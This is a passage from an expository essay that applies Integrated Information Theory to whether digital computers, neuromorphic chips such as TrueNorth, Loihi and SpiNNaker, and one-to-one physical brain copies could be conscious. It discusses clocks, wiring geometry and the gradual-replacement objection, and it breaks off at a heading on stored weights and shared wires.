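According to the 2018 paper, theorists of computation have independently adopted a restriction similar to the ban on overlap, because without it every open physical system could be said to carry out every computation. The ban was not originally meant to exclude computers. The requirement that each unit be irreducible is more specific to IIT. The reason given for it is that an analyst should not be able to make one thing out of parts that hardly interact.

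Tononi and Boly go further and claim that IIT's postulates already suffice to prove that present-day computers would not have our experience, even if they did everything we do. The no-sharing rule supports this claim well for a machine with one shared processor, but much less well for a machine with a small separate processor for each neuron, which would be a larger version of the dedicated digital circuit.

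### Who decides what the parts are

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026), Kanai and Ma argue, contrary to IIT, that a simulated brain could be conscious if it physically realises the right causal organisation, and that anyone who denies this must identify what structure is missing. They agree with IIT that an observer's labels are not enough. Each state that the description distinguishes must affect how the machine behaves when somebody perturbs it.

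That standard can be used to object to IIT's verdict on computers. The calculations treat logic gates as units because engineers divide chips into logic gates. But the number that represents neuron 5's voltage also makes a difference, since increasing it makes the simulated neuron fire sooner, which changes the numbers for its neighbours. Treating the gates as real units and the number as only a description therefore looks like a choice imposed from outside, and under IIT such choices should play no part.

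In IIT, the analyst does not choose a system's units. The analysis starts with the finest parts that anyone could manipulate and observe, considers every admissible grouping of them, and accepts the one with the highest φs. Gates, too, count as units only if grouping the parts into gates gives the highest φs. Marshall and colleagues accept that other levels can be useful for explaining and predicting a system, and call the units at those levels extrinsic. A simulated neuron might be useful in this way, but on their account it would not be a unit from the system's own perspective.

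This is a good reply in principle, but nobody has made the comparison for a real computer. The 117-unit model took gates as its smallest parts. A physical gate contains several transistors, so under the 2026 rules it would have to qualify as a unit before the analysis could include it, and no published calculation seems to have checked whether it does. Marshall and colleagues concede that nobody can know the full transition table of a physical system at the finest level, and that their rules can at most guide the search for likely units. For now, the choice of gates is a reasonable assumption about where φs would peak.

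Even a complete calculation would not settle the dispute with functionalists, because it would rely on IIT's no-sharing rule, which requires distinct neurons to be distinct in hardware. If a simulated neuron only has to make a difference under intervention to be real, two of them can use the same adder and still be distinct, since changing the number that represents one has different consequences from changing the number that represents the other. Someone who rejects the no-sharing rule can accept every φs value and still hold that the simulated neurons are real parts of the machine.

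## A one-to-one physical copy of the brain's neurons and connections

Simulated neurons that share one adder or processor fail IIT's rules because the shared machinery can belong to at most one of them. The direct remedy is to build a separate physical element for each neuron and a separate physical connection for each synapse, the junction through which one neuron influences another. IIT's proponents have accepted this design in principle since at least 2014, but they have said little about how to build it.

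In an endnote, Tononi and Koch saw no reason why a "hardware-level, neuromorphic model" of the human brain, one that did not run as software on a digital computer, could not one day approximate our level of consciousness. The only hardware they cited there was a neuromorphic network for classifying data.

Albantakis and Tononi went further in *What we are is more than what we do*, writing that a silicon brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are if it satisfied all of IIT's postulates and had a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's. This claim follows from the theory's definitions and leaves open whether any real circuit could meet these conditions. Farisco, Evers and Changeux (2024), in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?*, trace the same view to a 2015 article by Tononi, who reasoned that silicon elements could be neuron-like and have causes and effects similar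 to those of our neurons.

Koch was less specific in an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, saying that neuromorphic or quantum computers could in principle have much more integrated information than ordinary chips. None of these statements includes a φs value for a neuromorphic brain, or even for a small part of one.

### What the copy has to match

A copy that reproduces a recording of brain activity could still have the wrong causes inside. Suppose that neuron C fires whenever neurons A and B fire, and that A and B always fire together while researchers are recording. A copy of C that needs both inputs would fit the recording, and so would one that needs only one of them. The difference appears only if somebody makes A fire while keeping B quiet. IIT's transition table includes that case even if it never arises naturally, so the copy has to satisfy

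p_copy(s′ | do(s)) = p_brain(s′ | do(s)), for every s and s′

where do(s) means that an experimenter forces the system into state s, and s′ is the state that follows.

Nobody could check this row by row. If the noise in different neurons is independent, the table splits into one smaller table for each neuron, but a neuron with 1,000 inputs still has 2^1000, or about 10^301, possible input patterns. A century of recording in steps of 100 milliseconds would cover at most about 3 × 10^10 of them. Anyone making a copy will have to work out most of a neuron's responses from its physical make-up.

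The table's entries are probabilities, so the copy must also be as unreliable as the original neurons. If a certain input makes a neuron fire 80 per cent of the time, a silicon version that always fires matches the neuron's usual behaviour but not its probability in the table. A network made entirely of such deterministic parts would also score zero under the 2025 formula.

Speed matters less because the theory's formulas use time steps rather than seconds. A copy that ran a thousand times faster, with every delay shortened in proportion, would have the same transition table for a shorter step and therefore the same φs.

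The matched table entries must also belong to physically distinct elements that each count as a unit under IIT's rules and influence one another through their connections. Matching the table is not enough, because the 117-unit computer reproduced its target's transitions without having four separate units that acted on one another.

The copy's current state also matters, because the same wiring has a different cause-effect structure in a different state. A copy with the right connections but the wrong firing pattern would be like the same brain at another moment. For someone who hopes to survive as an emulation, this would presumably be a smaller loss than errors in the connections, which affect every later moment.

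### Silent neurons and disabled ones

Most theories of consciousness focus on neurons that are firing, but Campero and colleagues give IIT as an example of a theory in which even inactive elements matter. Tononi and Koch explain why with the example of someone watching an actress in a film. A neuron that would fire at the sight of a book stays silent. Its silence makes some past and future states of the system less likely, so it helps to specify the experience.

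If an experimenter disabled that neuron with a drug or with light (optogenetics), it would be just as quiet but would contribute nothing, like the unit that researchers froze off in the five-unit network. From this difference, Tononi and Koch predict that an almost entirely silent cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) could still support experience, perhaps something like the contentless awareness that some meditators aim for. The prediction is hard to test because a person would need cortical activity to describe the experience, so the cortex would no longer be silent.

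Because silent units differ from disabled ones, an engineer cannot omit neurons just because they never fired during a recording. Chip designers often cut the power to idle circuits to save energy, but doing so here can disable them. If an incoming spike restores the power in time for a circuit to respond as its neuron would have, the circuit is only silent. If the circuit has to wait for a central controller to restore the power, it is disabled until then, and the complex has one fewer unit.

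### How much biological detail

Real neurons do more than add up inputs and fire. Farisco and colleagues list features that artificial networks often leave out or simplify. Pyramidal cells, the main long-range neurons of the cortex, have separate sets of branches for signals travelling forward from the senses and signals returning from higher areas. Interneurons use the transmitter GABA to regulate their neighbours. Acetylcholine, dopamine and other chemicals adjust how strongly whole populations of neurons respond. Farisco and colleagues treat these mechanisms as a benchmark for artificial consciousness but do not call them necessary.

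Under IIT, if a branch of a neuron only helps to determine when the neuron fires, the copy must reproduce the branch's effect on the probability of firing, which any suitable circuit may do. If the branch is itself a unit, it needs its own element, and a design with one element per neuron has too few units. Which case applies depends on the grain at which φs is highest. Tononi and Koch thought this was likely to be neurons over about 100 milliseconds, rather than molecules over nanoseconds, and the one-to-one design depends heavily on that guess.

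In principle, researchers could start with one neuron. They would force its two sets of branches into every combination of on and off, record what followed, and calculate φs for the two sets together and for each set alone. The neuron could count as one unit only if the two sets together had a higher φs than either set alone. The researchers would then compare a network of whole neurons with the same network described branch by branch. Nobody appears to have done this for a realistic neuron, even in simulation.

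If neurons are the units, synapses do not also need to be units. A synapse's strength usually changes little within 100 milliseconds, so it acts as a fixed part of the table for a single step. A copy with frozen synapses could therefore have the right structure at first. But because it would not learn as the brain does, its table would soon differ from the one the brain would have had.

Chemicals that regulate whole populations of neurons may matter more than their lack of precise targets suggests. Tononi and Koch describe a simulation of several cortical areas in which such changes weakened the connections, which the model represented as added noise. With strong connections, the areas formed a single complex with a high Φ. As the connections weakened, Φ fell, and the system eventually broke into five small complexes with a Φ of 0.19 each, while the whole had only 0.03. The values come from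 a toy network and the 2014 version of the theory, but they suggest that a copy with perfect wiring could also break into small complexes if its general settings were those of deep sleep.

Electric fields are the hardest case because a map of synapses does not show them. Active neurons generate weak fields that can slightly shift the voltage of their neighbours. If this shift changes a neuron's probability of firing when its synaptic inputs are held fixed, IIT counts it as a connection even though no synapse exists, and the copy must reproduce its effect. If the change is too small to noticeably alter φs or the cause-effect structure, engineers can ignore it. Whether the effect is large enough to matter in the brain is an empirical question that IIT's own publications leave open.

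A copy that met all of IIT's criteria might still not count as conscious under other theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories by the level of description on which consciousness is thought to depend: behaviour, computation, intrinsic causal structure, the organism, or the organism together with its environment. IIT belongs at the level of intrinsic causal structure. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on a living, self-maintaining body could accept that the copy had the brain's causal structure but deny that this was enough for consciousness.

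### Which parts of the brain need copying

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Yet Tononi and Koch note that people who lose part or nearly all of it to a stroke develop slurred speech and an unsteady gait but report no loss of consciousness. They explain that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, so it should not form a large complex.

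Cerullo (2015), in *The Problem with Phi*, doubts that this supports IIT. He invented a deliberately trivial theory, which equates consciousness with information circulating in loops, and showed that it makes the same prediction. He also thinks a simpler explanation is that the cerebellum's job is to coordinate movement. This is a fair objection to using the cerebellum as evidence for IIT, but on either explanation an engineer would not need to copy the cerebellum's wiring to copy the experience.

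Removing the cerebellum leaves 17 billion neurons, and the complex, which Tononi and Boly place mainly in the posterior and central cortex, is probably smaller than that. Tononi and Koch also exclude the retina, the motor neurons of the spinal cord and the circuits that loop out of the cortex into deeper structures and back, although all of these can influence what someone experiences.

An emulation would still need some version of the excluded parts to speak and move normally. An ordinary computer could simulate them, because they would only have to deliver the right signals at the right times. A hybrid machine, with a one-to-one physical copy of the main complex and software simulating the rest, would then count as a conscious emulation under IIT. This follows from the theory's treatment of background conditions, although its proponents do not seem to have proposed such a machine.

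### How much wiring a copy would need

Nobody yet has the map of a human brain's neurons and connections needed to build a copy. When Koch gave his interview, his colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle were reconstructing one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, the most complex piece anyone had attempted. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

Neuroscientists commonly estimate that each neuron has between about 1,000 and 10,000 connections. At 1,000 each, 17 billion neurons would have 17 trillion connections. Combining 1,000 signals with ordinary two-input gates would take 999 gates per neuron, arranged in a tree ten layers deep. Analogue circuits don't need this tree, because currents from many synapse circuits add up on a single wire.

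Geometry is a bigger problem than gates. Suppose that every connection has its own straight wire, that neighbouring wires are 100 nanometres apart from centre to centre, and that a flat chip has ten layers of wiring. If each neuron's partners are chosen at random across a square of side S, the average wire is 0.521 S long. Ten layers with wire spacing d can hold a total length of 10 S²/d. Setting this equal to the length required gives

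S = 0.0521 × (1.7 × 10^13) × d ≈ 89 km

A solid block has room for wires to cross in a third direction, so its volume only has to equal the total wire length multiplied by d². The same calculation then gives a cube 34 centimetres wide. Wiring each neuron only to its nearest 1,000 neighbours reduces both figures:

| Wiring pattern | Flat surface with ten layers | Solid block |
|---|---|---|
| Each neuron to its nearest 1,000 | square, 15.5 m wide | cube, 1.8 cm wide |
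| Each neuron to 1,000 others at random | square, 89 km wide | cube, 34 cm wide |

The brain falls between the two rows, since most of its connections are short and a minority run long distances. These figures leave out the neuron circuits, power supply and cooling, but they overstate the wiring, because a biological neuron sends its signals along a single fibre that branches near its targets. Hardware could do the same without breaking IIT's rule against sharing, since the common trunk would carry only one neuron's signals.

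Tononi and Koch put the number of fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two halves of the brain, at 200 million. Spaced 100 nanometres apart, that many wires would need 20 metres of chip edge in one layer, or two metres in ten layers, but in a solid bundle they would fit into a square 1.4 millimetres wide. No existing manufacturing process can lay wires through a solid block in whatever directions a brain map requires. Most designers of neuromorphic chips therefore let many neurons share wires, which gives up the one-to-one connection.

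Using IIT, Tononi and Koch predict that if traffic through the corpus callosum, which connects the brain's hemispheres, gradually declined, a minimal further change would at some point split one mind into two. An emulation that put each hemisphere on its own module and saved wires by linking them too weakly could therefore contain two subjects under IIT, regardless of what it reported.

### The gradual-replacement objection

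Many philosophers doubt that the inner wiring of a neuron's substitute could matter at all. Their argument is a thought experiment, which *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) traces to a 1990 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. David Chalmers later developed it, and in 2015 two critics turned it against IIT. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers could replace a neuron with an artificial part that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.
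2. The rest of the brain would then behave as before, and so would the person, including everything the person said about being conscious.
3. Engineers could repeat this until no biological neuron was left, without any change in behaviour along the way.
4. During the process, consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade away or persist.
5. It is implausible that one neuron could make all the difference, and just as implausible that experience could fade while the person sincerely insisted that nothing had changed.
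6. So consciousness would persist, however the parts work inside.

This argument does not count against a one-to-one copy. If each artificial part qualifies as a unit and has its own connections, IIT also implies that consciousness persists. Critics had to change the procedure to produce a conflict. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines tiny robots that transmit each neuron's inputs to an outside computer, which calculates the response and sends it back. Once two neighbouring neurons are simulated, the connection between them also exists only in software. By the end, none of the feedback wiring that IIT requires remains, yet the person behaves as before.

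Cerullo's version is similar, except that the outside computer runs a feed-forward program. He concludes that the combined system would have a Φ of zero. That doesn't follow, because in IIT Φ is a property of the hardware, not the program. An ordinary computer contains feedback whatever program it runs, and any remaining biological neurons may still form a complex. But IIT does imply that the final system has nothing like the original experience, which is enough for his argument.

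Shanahan imagines that the person in the experiment is Giulio Tononi, who does not know what is happening to him. The resulting Twin Tononi keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then he learns that his neurons are inactive and that software produces everything he says. He can reject the evidence, deny his own consciousness or give up IIT's claim about simulations. Shanahan expects him to give up the claim. The real Tononi would have to reply that his twin is wrong about being conscious, although both men became certain through equivalent chains of cause and effect, neither of which includes high Φ as a step.

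### IIT's reply and its costs

IIT's proponents do not seem to have answered Shanahan or Cerullo directly, but Albantakis and Tononi's distinction between "doing" and "being" implies a reply. Reporting an experience is something a system does. The first two premises guarantee that what the person does stays the same, so unchanged reports cannot show whether anything else has changed. The related unfolding argument also relies on the fact that reports can stay the same when the wiring changes, in this case to challenge IIT's testability.

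The reply does not address premise 5. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) discusses the thought experiment as a challenge to its own view and gives a simpler version, in which a single replacement is too small to affect experience. Proponents of IIT can reject that claim outright, because the callosum prediction already allows a tiny physical change to have an all-or-none effect. Such jumps follow from the rule that only the set with the highest φs counts.

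Whether IIT predicts gradual fading, as Shanahan assumes, would depend on the wiring. In the ring of six units in which each copies its neighbour, if engineers move one unit's function to an outside computer that does not qualify as a unit, the other five form a one-way chain with a φs of zero, so a single replacement eliminates the whole complex. A network with many overlapping connections would still have other loops, so its complex would probably shrink in stages. The cortex is more like the second kind of network, so proponents of IIT have to defend the fading case.

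Halfway through the replacement, a person might have lost much of what they used to see and still describe the whole scene in detail. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) calls this a radical dissociation between experience and cognition. A footnote mentions that a reviewer asked for more reasons to think that cognitive states stay fixed during the replacement. IIT's proponents can accept that the person's words stay the same but deny that their beliefs do. Albantakis and Tononi hold that goals and intentions have to be meaningful to the system itself, and that complex behaviour is meaningless without consciousness. On that view, the final simulation does not falsely believe that it is conscious, because it has no beliefs in the relevant sense. This answer works less well for the middle of the process, because the half-replaced person still has some experience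 and presumably some beliefs.

Self-knowledge is the more serious difficulty, because IIT begins from each person's certainty of being conscious. If Tononi would have written the same axioms without any experience, his writing them is not evidence that he has any. A proponent can answer that this certainty comes from having the experience, and that nobody infers it from their own words. IIT's proponents also argue that a conscious whole, rather than its individual neurons, is the true cause of what a person does, so they would dispute Shanahan's description of the causal chain. Neither answer would help an outsider decide whether to believe Tononi or his twin.

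Shanahan tries to show that even believers in IIT would not rely on its conclusion that the simulation is not conscious. He imagines that engineers offer Tononi $10,000 to let them convert him into the simulation, torture it, erase its memory and restore his biological brain. If IIT is right, nobody would suffer. Shanahan doubts that even the most committed and impoverished supporter would accept. A refusal would show how confident people need to be in the theory before they treat a simulation's screams as harmless. It would not refute the theory, since people reasonably turn down such bets when they are only fairly confident. IIT implies that a one-to-one physical copy that passed its tests would feel the pain, so the theory could not be used to excuse torturing it.

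## Circuits with and without a central clock

A one-to-one copy of the brain built from digital parts would normally run on a clock, an oscillator whose signal sets when every storage element on the chip updates. Brains have no such part, but IIT's formulas do not imply that hardware must be clockless to satisfy the theory. A clock does affect the time step at which an analyst could find a complex.

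### What a clock does

Gates take time to respond, and some paths through a circuit are slower than others. Suppose two one-bit registers, A and B, have to swap values. If each copied the other as soon as it could, the faster one would overwrite its own value before the slower one had read it, and both would end up with the same value.

A clock prevents this. A typical register has two latches in series. While the clock is low, the first latch takes in the new value and the second still holds the old one. When the clock goes high, the first latch closes and the second copies its value. Both registers therefore read the old values before either changes. The designer mainly has to make the clock period longer than the delay along the slowest path between registers.

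Asynchronous, or clockless, circuits use local signals instead. The usual method is a handshake, in which a sender and a receiver share a request wire and an acknowledge wire:

1. The sender puts its data on the data wires and raises the request.
2. The receiver stores the data and raises the acknowledge.
3. The sender lowers the request.
4. The receiver lowers the acknowledge, and the next transfer can begin.

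The request signal must not arrive before the data. In a bundled-data circuit, the designer delays the request by more than the slowest data path takes. A dual-rail circuit has two wires for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1, so a signal on either wire shows that the bit has arrived.

### The clock as a background condition

An ordinary clock drives the registers but receives no input back. Any set that includes the clock therefore has a φs of zero, but the registers and gates may still form a complex without it.

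The clock is then a background condition. *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (2026) describes outside influences with an equation that fits a clock well:

p(x_{t+1}, w_{t+1} | x_t, w_t) = p(w_{t+1} | w_t) × ∏ p(x^i_{t+1} | x_t, w_t)

Here x stands for the states of the system's units, x^i for the state of one unit, and w for the outside influence. The clock can affect every unit's probabilities, but its next state depends only on its current state.

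A central clock does not prevent the units from forming a large complex. The networks that IIT's proponents use as examples, including the six-unit lattice with very high Φ, update all their units at once, as a clocked circuit does when observed once per cycle. If simultaneous updating ruled out a large complex, the theory's own best examples would not form one either. The ban on sharing parts between units does not rule it out either, because the clock does not carry signals from one unit to another.

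Some clock circuitry receives feedback. To save power, many chips have gates that stop the clock signal from reaching an idle block, and the block's activity may control those gates. Such a gate could belong to a complex, though the oscillator that generates the clock signal could not.

### A pair that interacts only while the clock is high

In one example, latch A is on and latch B is off. Each latch copies the other at every time step while the clock is high and holds its own state while the clock is low. All the values below use the 2023 formula.

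When the clock is low, A and B don't depend on each other, so cutting the link between them changes nothing and the pair's φs is 0. When the clock is high, the pair works like the perfect two-unit loop, so cutting either connection removes 1 ibit and cutting both removes 2. This suggests that the pair is then a complex.

However, that calculation covers only effects, and φs also depends on causes. For effects, Albantakis and colleagues hold the background at its present state. For causes, they work out which earlier background states could have led to the present one. The cause side of the gated pair therefore depends on where the clock was one step earlier:

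| Clock one step earlier | Clock now | Loss on cause side | Loss on effect side | φs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | Low | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | High | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| High | High | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If the clock changes at every step, only the two middle rows occur and the pair's φs never exceeds zero. If the clock stays high for five steps, the pair's φs is 2 in four of those steps.

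At this time scale, ordinary two-latch registers reduce the φs of the loop through A and B to zero throughout the clock cycle. The loop now has four latches, and in either clock phase two of them hold their values regardless of their inputs. A partition can therefore always cut one of the inactive links without any effect.

A time step that covers a full cycle can fix this. At that time scale, the clock is always in the same phase, and the two registers swap values at every step. The pair then has a φs of 2 ibits, more than the 1 ibit of a single latch that holds its own state at a finer time scale.

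The repair fails if the interactions cancel out within the cycle. Two latches that swap states twice while the clock is high end up with their original states, so neither depends on the other over that cycle and φs is 0. The 2025 formula also gives zero for perfectly reliable copying, whatever the time step.

The rules for larger units also pose a problem, because the first latch in a register drives the second and receives nothing back. The two latches together therefore have a φs of zero and do not count as one unit. The analyst could instead treat only the second latch as the unit and the first as background that carries the other register's signal, but nobody appears to have checked whether this satisfies all of the 2026 rules. Until somebody does, the case for clocked hardware depends on an assumption about which groupings in time IIT allows.

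### The time scale of a computer's fragments

IIT's proponents have said little about clocks. Tononi and Koch expected a computer to contain small complexes "at the very fast temporal scale of the computer clock", but mentioned the clock only to indicate the speed.

At one gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts a nanosecond, so the 100 milliseconds that Tononi and Koch suggest for human experience would cover 100 million cycles. Speed alone does not count against a chip, but if φs is highest over single cycles, the chip's units are probably gates or latches. An emulated neuron that takes thousands of cycles to update would then not be a unit.

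One of their notes suggests that they did not object to clocks inside the units. They imagine an Internet in which each computer signals that it is on, and the number of signals it receives changes its own chance of being on. They write that such a network could in principle form a complex of high Φ with whole computers as its units, and each of those computers would contain a clock. The 2026 rules would probably exclude this example for a different reason, since a computer that breaks into fragments is not an irreducible unit.

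According to another note, successive experiences should occupy separate windows of time, so the apparent stream of consciousness is really a series of snapshots. If so, experience in the brain also advances in steps, although no central oscillator times them.

### IIT in continuous time

The theory's formulas require a shared time step, which clockless and analogue circuits do not have. Albantakis and colleagues also assume that the system has a finite number of states and that its units are conditionally independent, meaning that once the previous state is known, learning one unit's new state reveals nothing more about another's. In these respects their mathematics fits a clocked chip better than a brain.

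Bolognesi (2019), in *Integrated Information in Process-Algebraic Compositions*, studied how asynchronous updates affect conditional independence in abstract networks rather than physical circuits. If exactly one randomly chosen unit updates at a time, independence fails, because a change in one unit shows that no other unit has changed. If each unit updates with probability one half, regardless of the others, independence holds for one step but fails over two. A change in the first step can affect several units in the second, creating correlations between them that the starting state does not explain. Simultaneous, deterministic updates preserve independence over any number of steps. A long time step is therefore easier to justify for a clocked circuit than for a clockless one.

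Very short steps, by contrast, give units too little time to affect each other. Suppose that two units are both on, and that at each step each unit copies the other with some probability and otherwise keeps its state. Under the 2023 formula, φs is 0.55 ibits when that probability is 0.5, 0.13 when it is 0.1, and 0.014 when it is 0.01. Shortening the step lowers the probability, and φs approaches zero as the step shrinks towards an instant. So a continuous system still needs a step of some definite length, and under IIT the correct length is the one that gives the highest φs.

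Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, argue that the 2014 version of the theory cannot be applied to physical systems in general. One objection is that this version's distance measure was arbitrary. The 2023 version replaced that measure, but two other objections still apply.

The theory's formulas for Φ require the next state to depend only on the present one, but many descriptions of real systems leave out information that affects the next state. In a clockless circuit, for example, a pulse may already be travelling along a wire. If the description lists only which gates are on, the next state also depends on when the sending gate switched. An analyst could try to fix this by adding segments of wire as extra units. Barrett and Mediano object that the theory has to compare all possible descriptions, so Φ is undefined if even one of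 them has memory, meaning that its next state also depends on past states.

The other objection concerns continuous states. IIT gives every possible state equal weight, which is impossible if a quantity has no upper limit. Barrett and Mediano use the example of a number that moves up or down by one at random, and an observer who records only whether it is above a threshold. If there are ten equally likely values above the threshold, a number above it stays above on the next step with probability 0.95, and with a hundred values the probability is 0.995. With no upper limit, the probability can't be calculated because there is no uniform distribution to start from.

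Chips largely avoid this problem because the power supply limits their voltages. But weighting all states equally still gives different probabilities depending on which quantity is used to describe the states. For example, the chance that a capacitor is above half its maximum voltage is 50 per cent if all voltages are equally likely, but 75 per cent if all stored energies are equally likely.

*The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory* (2020) extends the 2014 version to continuous time. The method is to set some units to their present state, average over every possible state of the rest, and follow the system as it evolves. The effect on a target unit is then the probability distribution that the target approaches as time goes to infinity:

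effect = lim_{t→∞} p(target at time t | chosen units now)

For causes, the paper uses the corresponding limit into the past. It also discusses using rates of change at the present moment or a fixed interval, but favors the limits where they exist.

This choice works poorly for circuits. A circuit that oscillates forever never settles, so the limit may not exist. A noisy circuit often settles into the same distribution whatever state it starts in, in which case its present state has no effect in the limit and its integrated information is zero. The paper does not present these definitions as satisfactory for IIT in general. They allow the rest of the theory's mathematics to work without time steps, but they do not provide a usable score for a clockless chip.

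Other researchers have changed the measure instead. Tajima and Kanai (2017), in *Integrated information and dimensionality in continuous attractor dynamics*, use the number of dimensions in the dynamics shared by a system's parts. *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021) applies a related measure to oscillating systems and finds that it peaks sharply when the systems are near a critical point and keep shifting between temporary patterns. Neither measure is φs, so a high value would not show that a circuit was a complex.

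More recent theoretical work, such as *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, still uses discrete steps. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) also does, modeling a system as a single transition between two moments. For now, scoring a clockless circuit requires approximating it with a model that advances in steps. This gap in the theory isn't evidence against the hardware, since it applies to the brain too.

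### What replaces the clock

Removing a clock usually means adding handshake circuits, which have causes and effects of their own. In the simplest case, the request signal takes the opposite of the acknowledge signal's previous state, and the acknowledge signal copies the request signal's previous state, so the two cycle through the four phases of the handshake indefinitely. The pair represents nothing about a neuron, but because each signal determines the other's next state, the 2023 formula gives the pair a φs of 2 ibits, the same as two units that copy each other.

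A one-way chain of processing stages has a φs of zero when a central clock times it. If handshakes replace the clock, acknowledgements travel back along the chain, so its φs may be above zero even though it computes the same function. But the complex might contain mostly handshake circuitry, in which case it would fail the requirement that it contain the emulated neurons.

In a bundled-data circuit, the stored data usually do not affect the handshake, because the request takes the same time to arrive whatever the data are. The handshake still determines when each latch opens, so it has the same one-way influence on the data as a clock. The latches also still spend much of their time holding their values. In a dual-rail circuit, the data wires themselves trigger the acknowledgement, but it indicates only that a bit has arrived, not whether the bit was a 0 or a 1.

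Removing the clock also does not stop simulated units from sharing hardware. If engineers replaced the clock of the 117-unit computer with handshakes, one multiplexer would still compute the next state of every simulated unit. A clocked chip with a separate circuit and separate connections for each neuron would be a better candidate, if IIT accepts a full clock cycle as the time step. A clockless chip would not need that assumption if its neuron circuits influenced one another continuously, but its designers would also have to avoid latches that wait for a handshake.

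## Digital spiking chips such as TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker

TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker are digital systems for running networks of spiking neurons. Each divides the work among many small cores that exchange spikes as messages, with no single fast clock driving the whole chip. This seems to make them better candidates for conscious emulation than an ordinary computer with one processor and one memory. But to save space, their designers made many neurons share each circuit and many connections share each wire, and under IIT both kinds of sharing make them worse candidates.

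### The machines and their size

IBM introduced TrueNorth in 2014. According to the company's paper, *A million spiking-neuron integrated circuit with a scalable communication network and interface*, the chip has 5.4 billion transistors and 4,096 cores. Engineers can join the chips into larger systems. *First Steps to an Efficient Scalable NeuroSynaptic Supercomputer* (Akopyan, 2016) describes one with 16 boards and 16 million neurons.

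Loihi 2 is the second generation of Intel's research chip. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that it has 128 cores. Other papers report slightly fewer, and *Efficient Video and Audio processing with Loihi 2* (2023) states that the number depends on the chip revision. Hala Point, a large machine made of Loihi 2 chips, can hold up to 1 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025).

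SpiNNaker2 comes from the University of Manchester and the Technical University of Dresden. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) reports that one chip can simulate more than 150,000 neurons in steps of one millisecond. Its cores are ordinary ARM processors, so the number of synapses depends on how the software uses memory.

| System | Cores | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons per core |
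|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth chip | 4,096 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 |
| Loihi 2 chip | up to 128 | about 1 million | 120 million | up to 8,192 |
| Hala Point | many Loihi 2 chips | up to 1 billion | 128 billion | up to 8,192 |
| SpiNNaker 2 chip | 152 | over 150,000 | depends on memory | about 1,000 |

None of these machines approaches the size of a human brain, and they are more limited by synapses than by neurons. When full, Hala Point has only 128 synapses per neuron. The brain's 17 billion neurons outside the cerebellum would fill 17 Hala Points, but their synapses would fill about 133, assuming 1,000 per neuron. *SpiNNaker2* (2024) describes a machine with 5 million cores, which would hold about 5 billion neurons at the rate in the table. *SpiNNaker 2* (2019) gives the designers' longer-term target as 10 million cores.

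### The path of one spike

A set of university lecture slides, *Spiking Networks Architecture*, explains what happens inside a TrueNorth core:

1. A packet arrives. The scheduler, a small memory, records which of the core's 256 input lines it is for and at which tick it is due. A tick normally lasts one millisecond.
2. When that tick comes, a controller goes through the core's 256 neurons one after another.
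3. For each neuron, the controller reads a 410-bit word from memory. The word shows which input lines connect to the neuron and holds its four possible weights, its potential (the running total of its inputs), its threshold and the address of its target.
4. If an active input line connects to the neuron, an arithmetic circuit adds the matching weight to the potential. It also applies a leak.
5. The circuit compares the potential with the threshold. If the potential is high enough, the neuron fires.
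6. The router sends out a packet with the target's address and delivery time. The packet travels from core to core over shared wires until it reaches the target core, where the scheduler records it.

The last step uses address-event routing, in which each spike travels as a digital packet that identifies its source or target. The cores pass packets by handshake, and an outside signal starts each tick (Carney, 2017).

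Loihi 2 works similarly. Incoming spikes enter a synapse block, which combines them with stored 8-bit weights, according to *Event-driven Robust Fitting on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025). A neuron block then runs a small program that updates the neurons and sends 24-bit spike messages to other cores. The cores have no common clock, but they wait for one another before starting the next time step.

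SpiNNaker 2 processes spikes and updates neurons mostly in software. Each spike is a packet with a 32-bit key that identifies its source. The chip's router looks up the key in a table of about 16,000 entries and copies the packet to every processor or neighbouring chip listed in the matching entry. Each receiving processor stores the key in memory. At the next millisecond, a timer wakes the processor, which looks up the target neurons, adds the weights to their inputs and then updates its neurons one after another.

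### One circuit for 256 neurons

Published descriptions of TrueNorth conflict on whether its neurons share one arithmetic circuit, which matters a great deal under IIT. *Sparse Coding Using the Locally Competitive Algorithm on the TrueNorth Neurosynaptic System* describes each core as having 256 arithmetic units, one for each neuron. But *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) describes a single time-multiplexed circuit that serves up to 256 neurons, and *BayesianSpikeFusion* calls the neurons "virtual" for this reason.

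The second account is more credible because it matches both the step-by-step description of the core and an IBM patent, *Multiplexing physical neurons to optimize power and area* (2015). In the patent, Alcarez-Icaza Rivera, Arthur and colleagues describe a controller that reads each neuron's entry from memory in turn at every time step. The aim is to save power and chip area. The 256 arithmetic units are presumably the neurons as a programmer sees them.

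Loihi 2 appears to share its circuits even more heavily. The published layout shows one synapse block and one neuron block per core, and these blocks would have to serve up to 8,192 neurons.

Giving each neuron a separate circuit would take many more transistors, but not an absurd number. According to the slides, TrueNorth's neuron circuit has 924 gates, plus 348 for generating random numbers. A million copies would take about 1.3 billion gates, or 5.3 billion transistors at four per gate, roughly as many as the whole chip has now. The chip would also need a memory that could supply all the neurons at once.

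### Stored weights and shared wires

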